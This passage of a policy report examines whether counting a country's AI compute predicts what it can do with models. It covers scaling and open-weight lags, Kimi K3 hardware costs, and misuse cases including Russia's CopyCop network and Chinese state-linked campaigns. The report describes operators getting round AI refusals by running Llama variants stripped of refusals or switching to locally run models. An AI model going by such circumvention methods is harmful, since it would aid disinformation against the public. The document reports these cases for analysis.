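Gundlach and colleagues then imagine two developers who both start with $1,000. One spends $1,000 on each new model for ever. The other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, as the largest developers have been doing. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. With their figures, the gap between the two models develops like this:

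| Year | Budget of the growing developer | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.19 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The richer developer's advantage peaks after a little over three years. By year ten, that developer is spending 336,000 times as much as the other, but its advantage has fallen to less than half its peak. The timing is uncertain. With an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, the peak comes after about ten years.

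People who only want to run a model catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the size of the model someone can run on a fixed budget grows ninefold each year, including gains from techniques such as distillation. Eventually that budget is enough to run the best model there is. This assumes that the best model is available to run, and a closed model is available only as long as its developer allows it.

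The evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best had come much closer to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro by 2025. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap appeared constant or even growing, though they call those data inconclusive. The comparison by size is more relevant to someone with a single graphics card, because the card's memory limits the size of the model whatever the price per token. The 2026 Qwen models are more encouraging than anything in those data.

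Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning like R1's, which has since become standard. The equation describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. During reinforcement learning, R1 instead learned from its own attempts at problems.

### Why the answer depends on the metric

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up partly by the same researchers, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures capability. The paper calls a metric meek if the gap between the developer with the growing budget and the one with the fixed budget eventually falls to zero, and mighty otherwise.

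Any metric with a maximum, such as a test score that stops at 100%, is meek because the slower developer eventually approaches the same limit as the faster one. A metric without a maximum is normally meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and many metrics don't grow that slowly.

Models can converge on one metric while diverging on another. Suppose a task has many steps and a model fails if it gets any step wrong. The table shows how a lower error rate per step affects the model's chance of completing a ten-step task and the length of the longest task it completes half the time.

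| Errors per step | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

If the leader always makes a tenth as many errors as the follower, its error rate is 0.1% when the follower's is 1%, and they are about nine percentage points apart on the ten-step task. Once both have improved tenfold, they are less than one point apart, but the leader's advantage in task length has grown from about 620 steps to about 6,200. An official who needs ten-step tasks done will soon stop noticing the difference between the models, while one who wants a model to run a long operation without supervision will notice it more and more.

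This is similar, but not identical, to the distinction between fixed-threshold and adversarial tasks. Performance on a fixed-threshold task has a maximum, so developers with small budgets can catch up, but in a direct contest even a tiny lead may be enough to win. Fogelson and colleagues mention chess, where a cheap smartphone can now beat any world champion but would still lose to a stronger chess program.

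Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that export controls on chips only delay a rival if capability has a ceiling that matters, but can maintain a lasting gap if it doesn't. They warn that the delay may be long, and that the leaders may pull further ahead before the gap begins to close. The delay could be shorter for a country that only runs models trained elsewhere, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that such users catch up sooner than those who train their own.

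### The dispute over what R1 showed about compute

R1 came out days after the US government published a new rule on chip exports. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% in one day. Many investors and commentators took R1 as proof that good AI no longer required enormous compute, and some concluded that the export controls had failed. Others, including Pilz's co-author Lennart Heim, replied that chips still limit how much research a company can do and how many users it can serve.

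The case for the first view rests on R1's low training cost and strong performance. R1 matched o1 on contest mathematics. DeepSeek trained it on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

But the $294,000 covers only turning V3 into R1. DeepSeek had reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3 itself, 19 times as many as the 147,000 for R1. Neither figure includes failed experiments, such as Guo and colleagues' disappointing trials with small models and their abandoned attempts to reward individual steps of reasoning. They had to move to models of 32, 230 and finally 671 billion parameters before reinforcement learning alone worked well. A company with fewer chips could have tried fewer of these ideas. Guo and colleagues list sufficient compute among the requirements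 for reinforcement learning.

Later events also fit the theory better than they fit the headlines. R1 shows the access effect, since DeepSeek reached a level that OpenAI had reached shortly before. The performance effect followed within three months, when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. It scored 83% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, against 71.5% for R1. DeepSeek had published its methods, so companies with far more chips could use them too.

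R1 was also less useful than one would expect from its scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that people use the best open-weight models of 2026 for economically valuable work but that no one used R1 that way. "No one" is surely too strong, but although R1 did well in mathematics contests, it couldn't use tools, which obviously limited its value for office work.

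Heim's side has the better argument about the number of users, and reasoning models have strengthened it. On a set of contest problems from 2024, R1 solved 62% and GPT-4o solved 25%. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's answers averaged 711 tokens. The extra accuracy therefore took about 12 times as many tokens, and producing them requires chips.

The same arithmetic is much less discouraging for a small user. An RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 gigabytes per second from its memory, and it has to read all 16 gigabytes of a 32-billion-parameter student's 4-bit weights for each token. That allows at most about 110 tokens per second for a single request. If the student writes as much as R1 did, each problem takes at least 80 seconds, and the card can do at most about 1,100 a day. That would be plenty for a planning staff of 20 people. A tax office with a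 million such problems a day would need about 90 cards, even if each could handle ten requests at once without slowing down, and a count of chips is meant to capture purchases of that size.

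## Kimi K3, an open-weight model that needs a server cluster

The most capable open-weight models don't fit on a gaming graphics card. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 for download on 27 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-R1 and a hundred times as many as Qwen3.8-27B. Running it takes at least one of the newest data-centre servers, and Moonshot recommends eight times that much hardware. K3.1 Pro, a successor of the same size, followed in November.

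### What Moonshot released

K3 divides most of its parameters into 896 groups called experts. For each token, the network uses 16 of them, plus two that are always active. Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters, less than 4% of the 2.8 trillion total. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, gave about 50 billion. That figure is 16/896 of the total, a calculation that leaves out the parts of the network that every token uses. All 896 experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may use any of them.

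Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The clause doesn't affect a ministry that runs K3 for its own staff, because the ministry isn't selling access.

### From parameters to servers

At 4 bits per parameter, the memory rule gives 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stores the experts at 4 bits but keeps other parts of the network at higher precision. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, shows that this difference affects which hardware can hold the model. Eight of Nvidia's B200 cards have 1,536 gigabytes of memory in total, which is 25 gigabytes too little for the download, though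 enough for the 1.4-terabyte estimate. Eight of the newer B300 cards have 2,304 gigabytes and can hold it.

The table compares three sets of hardware that can run K3. The rents are Spheron's spot-market prices from 12 November 2026. On the spot market, the owner can take a machine back without notice. The speeds come from Spheron; Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of Nvidia hardware; and *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a report by the small hosting company Umans.

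| Hardware | Memory | Rent per hour | Output tokens per second, one request | Output tokens per second, many requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 (one server) | 2,304 GB | $54 | 101 | 907 |
| 16 B200 (two servers) | 3,072 GB | $84 | 80 | 431 |
| 32 H100 (four servers) | 2,560 GB | $70 | 6 | 14 (four requests) |

The H100s are so slow partly because they cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers directly and have to expand the weights to 16 bits. vLLM is a widely used program for running models, and its announcement, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), lists support only for Nvidia's two latest generations and AMD's MI355X. The older V100s that put a country in the Oxford map's Compute South could not run K3 with vLLM, so the map's distinction between chip generations is relevant again for models of this size.

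At Spheron's price, one B300 server costs about $472,000 a year to rent. *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, by SemiAnalysis, a research company that tests AI hardware, uses much lower rents of $2.26 to $3.00 per card per hour, or $158,000 to $210,000 a year for the server. Prices change quickly, and Spheron saw the spot price of H100s double in one afternoon. Makers seldom publish purchase prices for these servers, but the rents suggest a price in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Nvidia's own B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen American households.

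Moonshot recommends using 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Eight B300 servers, the minimum for 64 accelerators, would cost between $1.3 million and $3.8 million a year and draw about 112 kilowatts before cooling. The recommendation is sensible for a company with many customers who send long documents, but a single office can manage with one server.

A government could therefore easily afford the minimum hardware, but a hobbyist could not. A year's rent for one server is about a ninth of the grant for the University of Cape Town's shared facility in the CNAS index. Even 64 B300s would be only about a thousandth of 1% of the world's AI compute, so they would not show up in Epoch AI's national shares, just as a gaming card does not. But the B300s would be easier to block than a gaming card, because export controls can cover the newest chips.

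### Speed and number of users

Dividing memory speed by the size of the active weights gives an upper limit on tokens per second, as it did for the RTX 5090. K3's active weights take up about 52 gigabytes at 4 bits, and eight B300s can read about 64,000 gigabytes per second. The limit is therefore over 1,200 tokens per second, while Openzeka measured 101.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) helps explain the difference. It fitted a mathematical model of inference to 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model and found that the chips achieved about 30% of their theoretical memory speed, and that communication between chips and other overheads added 5 milliseconds per token. With those values, K3 needs 7.7 milliseconds per token, 2.7 to read its weights and 5 for the overheads, which gives a speed of about 130 tokens per second.

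A server can produce many more tokens per second in total when it handles requests together, because it can read a set of weights once and use them for several requests. Openzeka got 1,759 tokens per second from one B300 server with 64 requests, or about 27 per request, but its prompts and answers were only 128 tokens long. With prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,000, Umans got 552 tokens per second from 16 requests. The same server peaked at 907 tokens per second. Two servers, one to read the prompts and one to write the answers, could serve 64 requests while generating each answer at 32 tokens per second or more.

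Some published figures are much higher. SemiAnalysis reports 6,083 tokens per second for each B300 card, which would be nearly 49,000 for a server. That figure includes the tokens K3 reads as well as those it writes, and a coding agent adds to the tokens read by resending a long history at every step.

A server can have many more users than simultaneous requests, since people spend time reading the answers and thinking about the next question. Openzeka uses this formula:

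users = simultaneous requests × (1 + pause between questions ÷ time per answer)

One server supports 427 users if it handles 32 requests at once, each answer takes 3.65 seconds, and users pause for 45 seconds between requests. Those answers are very short, and K3 always reasons before it replies. An answer of 3,000 tokens, including the reasoning, would take 87 seconds at Umans's speed for 16 requests at once. If users paused for ten minutes between questions, the server could then support about 126 of them, enough for a planning staff but too few for a national health service.

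Long agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, sharply reduce how many requests the servers can handle at once. On two B200 servers, Umans's first setup could safely run only two such tasks at once. Another setup had enough memory for about 150, but total output stayed near 430 tokens per second, so each task would get about three tokens per second.

### How far K3 is behind

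By Moonshot's own figures, K3 matches the best closed models of July 2026 on some tests and is well behind them on others. It scored 93.5% on the science test GPQA Diamond, between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 92.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists in many subjects, K3 scored 43.5% without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3%. On research-level physics problems, K3 scored 23.4% and Sol scored 32.3%.

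Researchers therefore combine many tests and express the result as a lag. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, and the average gap at 8 points on its Capabilities Index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

An eight-point gap is larger than a four-month lag suggests. Epoch AI compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. This may be partly because the frontier advances in jumps. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025 with 153.5, so the lag measured from Gemini is five months. But K2.6 was barely better than GPT-5, which had reached 150.0 eight months earlier, in August 2025. The margins of error on these scores are also wide enough to change the estimated lag by months.

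Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first closed model that had reached its score. K3 was 95 days behind on the day its weights came out, compared with 130 days for R1. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so a country that downloads one model and keeps it for two years will be two years further behind.

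The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. A government that chose it because it distrusts Chinese models would be about three months further behind. Ergo would need less hardware, however. Its 1.1 trillion parameters would take about 550 gigabytes at 4 bits and could just fit on a server with eight H100s.

*How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on an online forum, gives the most pessimistic estimate. It uses about 110 results from 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions.

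Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also train on similar ones. If open-weight developers do more of this, their models will look better on public tests than they are. But there are few private results, and the lag will look longer than it was if an evaluator tests an open-weight model late or not at all. Still, no developer has trained on a ministry's files, so its work is more like a private benchmark, and it would be safer to plan for a lag of eight months than three.

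These estimates also use different dates. Epoch AI averaged over the first months of 2026, before K3 existed, while Raschka used the best model available on one day in December. K3.1 Pro's smaller lag may mean that open-weight developers have gained ground, but it could equally reflect a good release and a different index.

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Developers test new models before releasing them and may use them internally for months, so, as Raschka notes, they may have reached these scores earlier than the release dates suggest. Open-weight models are therefore probably further behind the best model in existence than these estimates show. The extra lag matters to someone whose opponent is a developer, or a government with early access to a developer's models, but not to an official choosing between downloading an open-weight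 model and subscribing to a closed one, who can't get the unreleased model either way.

Open-weight developers also have unreleased models. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service for 11 days before it published the weights. The earlier launch reduces Moonshot's own lag but doesn't help anyone waiting to download the weights.

### What a few months mean in capability

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

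If open-weight models follow the same path some months later, the frontier's advantage is

advantage = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

The table applies this to the published lags.

| Estimate | Lag | Frontier's advantage in task length | Open-weight task length if the frontier is at 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| Epoch AI, average for early 2026 | 4 months | 2.2 times | 12 hours |
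| Raschka, Ergo | 177 days | 3.1 times | 9 hours |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 4.7–6.9 times | 4–6 hours |

If a developer has also had a better model in-house for four months, K3.1 Pro's three months become seven, and the advantage becomes about 3.8 times.

The calculation assumes that the lag on a general index is also the lag on long tasks, which nobody has shown for K3. It also assumes a steady doubling time. If progress slowed to a doubling every seven months, a three-month lag would shorten the time horizon by only a factor of 1.35. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with answers a program can check, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole. A 15-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean K3.1 Pro can replace an official for two days.

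How much a factor of 1.8 matters depends on the task, as Fogelson and colleagues' argument would predict. If the frontier model gets 0.1% of steps wrong, the open-weight model gets 0.18% wrong. On a ten-step task that a single wrong step would ruin, the frontier model succeeds 99.0% of the time and the open-weight model 98.2%. A censor or a tax clerk would never notice, but the same difference in error rates could decide a long operation against a well-equipped defender.

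### How many AI workers a country can run

If AI systems do the work of officials, analysts or researchers, a country's compute limits how many of these systems can work at once and for how long. This is the best argument for continuing to count chips. A country that downloads K3 can copy the file as often as it likes, but each running copy needs memory and processing time.

A ruler can replace clerks with surprisingly little hardware. Suppose 3,000 clerks each decide 30 files a day, and K3 needs 5,000 tokens per file, mostly for reasoning. That is 450 million tokens a day. One B300 server, at the 552 tokens per second that Umans measured, generates about 48 million a day. Ten servers would be enough, and renting them would cost about $4.7 million a year. A smaller model could probably handle many of the files for less. This only works if software can do the clerks' work, and somebody would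 still have to check the decisions.

Research is much more expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Its top researchers used as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). At Spheron's price, $2,400 a day would rent nearly two B300 servers around the clock. Giving 3,000 people that much would cost $2.6 billion a year and take about 5,600 servers with 44,000 cards, more than ten times as many as Abu Dhabi's government cloud has.

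Renting one K3 server for an office of 20 people comes to $65 per person per day, about a thirty-seventh of what the median OpenAI researcher uses at list prices. List prices are higher than what OpenAI pays to run its own models, and heavy use doesn't prove that every dollar is well spent. But even if the OpenAI figure is five times too high, the researcher still uses about seven times as much as each person in the office.

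The difference between countries is even larger. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of all AI computing power, could generate 500 million tokens per second on long agent tasks with a model like Kimi K2.6. That is enough for about 14 million tasks at once, at 35 tokens per second each. Most of those chips are presumably in the United States, which has 72% of the world's AI compute. A country with ten servers might run a few hundred tasks at once.

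This disadvantage may grow. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens has been rising about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them has been growing about 3.4-fold. It expects frontier models to become more expensive and ordinary users to shift to smaller ones. It calls its estimates highly uncertain, putting current demand anywhere from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Better algorithms will ease the shortage somewhat.

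Compute stock is therefore a good guide to whether a country can use AI across its economy or do research with thousands of agents, but it doesn't reliably show whether a faction can use AI to staff a headquarters.

### Renting K3 from someone else

A country without chips can rent them or pay a company abroad that already runs K3. When K3 was released, Willison found seven providers offering it on the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Umans, which had no advance notice and no partnership with Moonshot, was serving K3 to customers by the end of that day. There is also plenty of hardware outside the big laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most resources probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

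For light use, paying by the token is far cheaper than renting a dedicated server. Suppose 20 officials each ask 50 questions a day, with 8,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output per question. That would cost $69 a day at OpenRouter's usual price. A dedicated B300 server costs $1,294 a day at Spheron's spot price, nearly 19 times as much, and only becomes competitive at close to full load.

The money would buy them independence. If they used a hosted copy of K3 instead, the host's government could order the host to read their questions or cut them off. The licence also gives Moonshot some control over hosting. Interconnected, a newsletter on AI and technology policy, notes that almost every cloud company that resells models is above the licence's $20 million threshold, so the larger hosts need Moonshot's agreement to offer K3.

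Open weights nevertheless make hosted access much harder to cut off completely. If the developer of a closed model refuses to serve a country, no other provider may offer that model. K3 customers can switch to another provider, perhaps in another country, and get the same model. A government could also keep the 1.56-terabyte file on an ordinary disk and load it onto whatever servers it can rent. If a host turned it away, it would lose access to the hardware but keep the model.

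In normal times, then, third-party hosting makes domestic compute a poor measure of who can use a good model. Hosting is less useful to people who need secrecy. An army officer planning to arrest the president would have to send the plan to a foreign company that could pass it on, so the officer might well be better off with a weaker model on a machine in their own building.

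## Propaganda and military projects built on downloaded models

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, is the best-documented group to choose a weaker model on its own machine. By September 2025, the network had set up more than 300 sites that year, most of them posing as news outlets in France, Germany and the United States, according to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future. Police and military researchers in China have also used downloaded models, but what they achieved is harder to establish.

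### CopyCop's server

Recorded Future believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs CopyCop with support from a Moscow institute called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The network probably uses one of two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that other people had modified so that they no longer refuse requests.

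The evidence for this is circumstantial but fairly strong. Some of the articles contain leftover model output that lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to the official cutoff for Llama. Dougan has spoken publicly about an uncensored Llama, and a French television interview showed one of his scripts calling a program that runs models locally. An ordinary laptop could run a model of this size.

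According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the institute built its own server because foreign hosting companies would have blocked its work. The GRU helped pay for the server, the rent of the apartment where it stands, and at least 100 websites.

Independence from Western companies lowered the quality of CopyCop's articles. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following other instructions, and Recorded Future blames this for some of CopyCop's published mistakes. One article includes model output requesting an explanation of what the text is supposed to say. A better model would have made fewer such mistakes, but an editor who read the articles before publication would also have caught them. In January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for spreading Russian news and asked the state news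 agency TASS for articles to train one on.

### Writing, accounts and audiences

At its height around the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people publishing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. If each piece were 500 tokens long, one RTX 5090 gaming card running a 32-billion-parameter model could write the week's text in about an hour and a quarter. But the agency's staff also made images, created fake personas and ran 470 pages, accounts and groups that reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. Researchers still disagree about whether the posts changed anything.

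The best evidence on what AI adds comes from *Generative propaganda*, a study of a propaganda site with ties to Russia. After the site adopted AI, it published more articles on a broader range of topics. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, but the experiment didn't measure how many people would have come across them on their own.

Much of the text CopyCop generates with its model probably has few readers. Recorded Future found 35 new CopyCop sites aimed at Americans, and only six had carried the network's own stories or received any mention on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news. Republishing news makes a site look genuine until the operators need it for a false story, and it also let the network add sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

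People at the institute, and sometimes Dougan himself, prepare the stories meant to do damage, which often rely on forged documents or fake whistleblower interviews. Pro-Russian influencers then spread them. A fake video about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president in 2024, had nearly 5 million views on X in less than 24 hours, according to Microsoft figures in AlterNet's *Russian and Iranian entities sanctioned for 2024 election interference attempts*. Researchers think Dougan's network was probably behind it. An 8-billion-parameter text model could have written a script for the video but couldn't have produced it or found the audience.

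Recorded Future rates the network's reach at three or four, and occasionally five, on a six-point scale that measures how far a story spreads but not whether anyone believes it. A four means that a story has reached the mainstream media.

The Russian group Rybar provides a clearer test of how much the audience matters, although it used ChatGPT and not a downloaded model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven tweets that one user generated with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The tweets' wording differed, but hardly enough to explain why one had more than 2,600 times as many views as the other.

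The same user asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for interfering in African elections using local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000. A gaming card able to run a model that could write all the project's text would cost less than half a percent of that.

### A campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

Downloaded models make it harder for a developer to stop a campaign by refusing to help. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

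The user's other reports described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, thinks the group probably used a different model to prepare the Takaichi campaign. OpenAI's account does not identify the hardware.

The campaign failed, at least in public. Its YouTube videos had at most four views each, most of its tweets got no response, and its most popular picture on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. By the user's own count, the platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days, a problem that a better model would not have solved. Some of the group's other methods, such as threatening critics directly, may have worked better, but the evidence for them comes largely from status reports whose writers had reason to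 exaggerate.

It is odd that someone with access to DeepSeek and Qwen was using ChatGPT, but the user may have found it better or more convenient. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another China-linked group that asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying, and ChatGPT again refused to write personal attacks. These groups evidently still see some advantage in hosted models, even though an American company can read what they are planning.

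### Simulated campaigns on consumer hardware

Puri (2026) argues in *Small models, big threats* that rules based on large amounts of compute miss the dangers of small models. Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, collected scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard that averages six tests. For each date, Puri took all the models that had reached a given average score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes, so a quarter of those models were no larger.

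The model size needed to reach an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. (The figure is "more than tenfold" in the abstract and "as much as 10X" in the conclusion.) A tenfold drop is the difference between a 70-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one.

The tenfold figure is less precise than it looks, because the 25th percentile depends on which models people upload. If hobbyists post hundreds of variants of one good small model, the percentile falls even though nobody has made a smaller model that reaches the score. A score of 35% is also modest, as the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. Puri acknowledges that developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks. The downward trend is surely real, however, since Epoch AI's comparison and the Qwen models of 2026 also show it.

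Puri then estimated the hardware needed to repeat several real campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. The campaigns included political bots, e-mail fraud, fraud with cloned voices and fake nude images. Puri measured the computation needed for each piece of text, sound or image on a V100, a chip from 2017, and ran many simulations with different lengths, quantities and model sizes. The resulting range was then widened by a factor of ten in each direction to allow for anything left out. Ten V100s, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for even the highest estimates.

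A separate calculation for the political bots supports this result. Puri based the bot simulation on 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks around the Brexit referendum. Its largest version has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens, in 15 days. At 110 tokens per second, one RTX 5090 would finish in about 25 hours. If the model reasoned before each post and used ten times as many tokens, the card would need ten and a half days, still within the 15 days.

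The simulation leaves out the difficult parts, though. It assumes that the operator gets 13,000 working accounts for free, that the platform leaves them alone, and that people see the posts. The e-mail fraud likewise starts with the attacker already inside the company's e-mail system. Puri chose the Brexit campaign because people think it influenced the vote, but the simulation shows only that a small machine could have written the tweets and doesn't test whether they changed anyone's mind.

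Another assumption is that small models write well enough, which Puri admits is not fully proven. Puri cites an experiment by Hackenburg and others in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages about as persuasive as those of many larger models. This suggests that writing a single political message is close to a fixed-threshold task. But participants in such experiments read the message because the researchers ask them to, whereas a bot's messages have to compete for attention.

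A better argument for volume is that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen several times, an effect that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls well established. An operator can use a model to reword the same claim cheaply for many accounts. Repetition only helps if the same people see several of the posts, so the operator still needs accounts with followers.

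Puri finds that predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes more computation than any of the simulated campaigns. A national count of compute detailed enough to include such a campaign would also have to include every biology laboratory that does this work, and no one could use it to tell the two apart. Puri accepts that limits on compute would be more effective against uses whose harm grows with scale, such as mass surveillance.

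### ChatBIT and DeepSeek in the Chinese military

In the Reuters investigation *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) found a June 2024 paper about a tool called ChatBIT. Six Chinese researchers wrote the paper, including some from two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, an American model, on 100,000 military dialogues so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence.

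According to the ChatBIT paper, the tool beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but the paper does not explain how this was measured. Reuters could not confirm the tool's abilities or the computing power behind it, and found no evidence that the PLA had put it into service.

Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already done that training and the Chinese team only had to adapt the result. Still, a model can probably learn military vocabulary from so few records more easily than it can learn military judgement.

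The adaptation would have needed very little compute. A server with eight H100s could have finished in about an hour, assuming 500 tokens per dialogue, three training passes through the dialogues, and chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop anyone who already had the weights.

By 2025 the PLA had turned to Chinese models. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement notices from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters counted about a dozen such tenders that year, according to Taiwan News (2025). Both counts are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that the PLA's procurement platform publishes every day. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts, and one of the largest suppliers builds its machines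 mainly around Huawei's chips.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, gives examples of requests from PLA units. One asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, draft documents and analyse flight paths, another wanted to control groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted a model for propaganda and "psychological attack". These requests don't show that the systems were delivered or worked. The Jerusalem Post reports that the PLA issued a tender in November 2024 for robot dogs that would scout in packs, but that Reuters couldn't find out whether anyone had supplied them. The state-owned arms company Norinco did unveil a vehicle in February 2025, the P60, which is powered by DeepSeek and can carry out support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres per hour, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones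 could redefine warfare* (2025).

Some of the Chinese military writing about DeepSeek seems confused. Cheung and Lau report that experts at an army academy consider R1 too large for small vehicles and prefer the "more compact" V3. But R1 is V3 with further training, so the two are the same size. Another paper suggests that DeepSeek is small enough for drones, which could be true only of the distilled models. Chinese police forces mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents, and their more ambitious projects are still pilots.

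McFaul and Bresnick argue that compute still matters because Chinese companies trained many of the PLA's models on American-designed chips, so export controls that slow those companies will also slow the PLA. This is a good argument about China, where the military depends on domestic developers for its next model. It applies much less to a small state that downloads its models, because the compute that determines their quality is in other countries.

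The PLA also wants chips of its own. In May 2025, one of its laboratories asked for 16 H100s to research radar and infrared signatures with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek-70B is presumably the Llama model that DeepSeek trained by distillation. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, about nine times what a 70-billion-parameter model needs at 16 bits per parameter, so the laboratory probably wanted to train models or run many experiments at once. A chip count is more relevant to that work than to answering questions from a few officers.

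Open weights probably made less difference in the DeepSeek cases than in ChatBIT's. The Chinese government could presumably have obtained a closed model from a Chinese company, but it could not have obtained Llama from Meta that way.

### Could a compute count have predicted these cases?

Ukraine's military runs models on even less compute. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that it uses large numbers of small models on Nvidia Jetson Orin boards, each roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. These models have only millions of parameters and are not language models. A narrow military task can therefore require very little hardware, whether or not the army downloaded the weights.

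| Case | Model | Hardware | Documented result | Would national compute have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | A server in an apartment | Over 300 sites in 2025, and some widely shared stories | No |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Probably DeepSeek or Qwen | Unknown | Almost no views | No |
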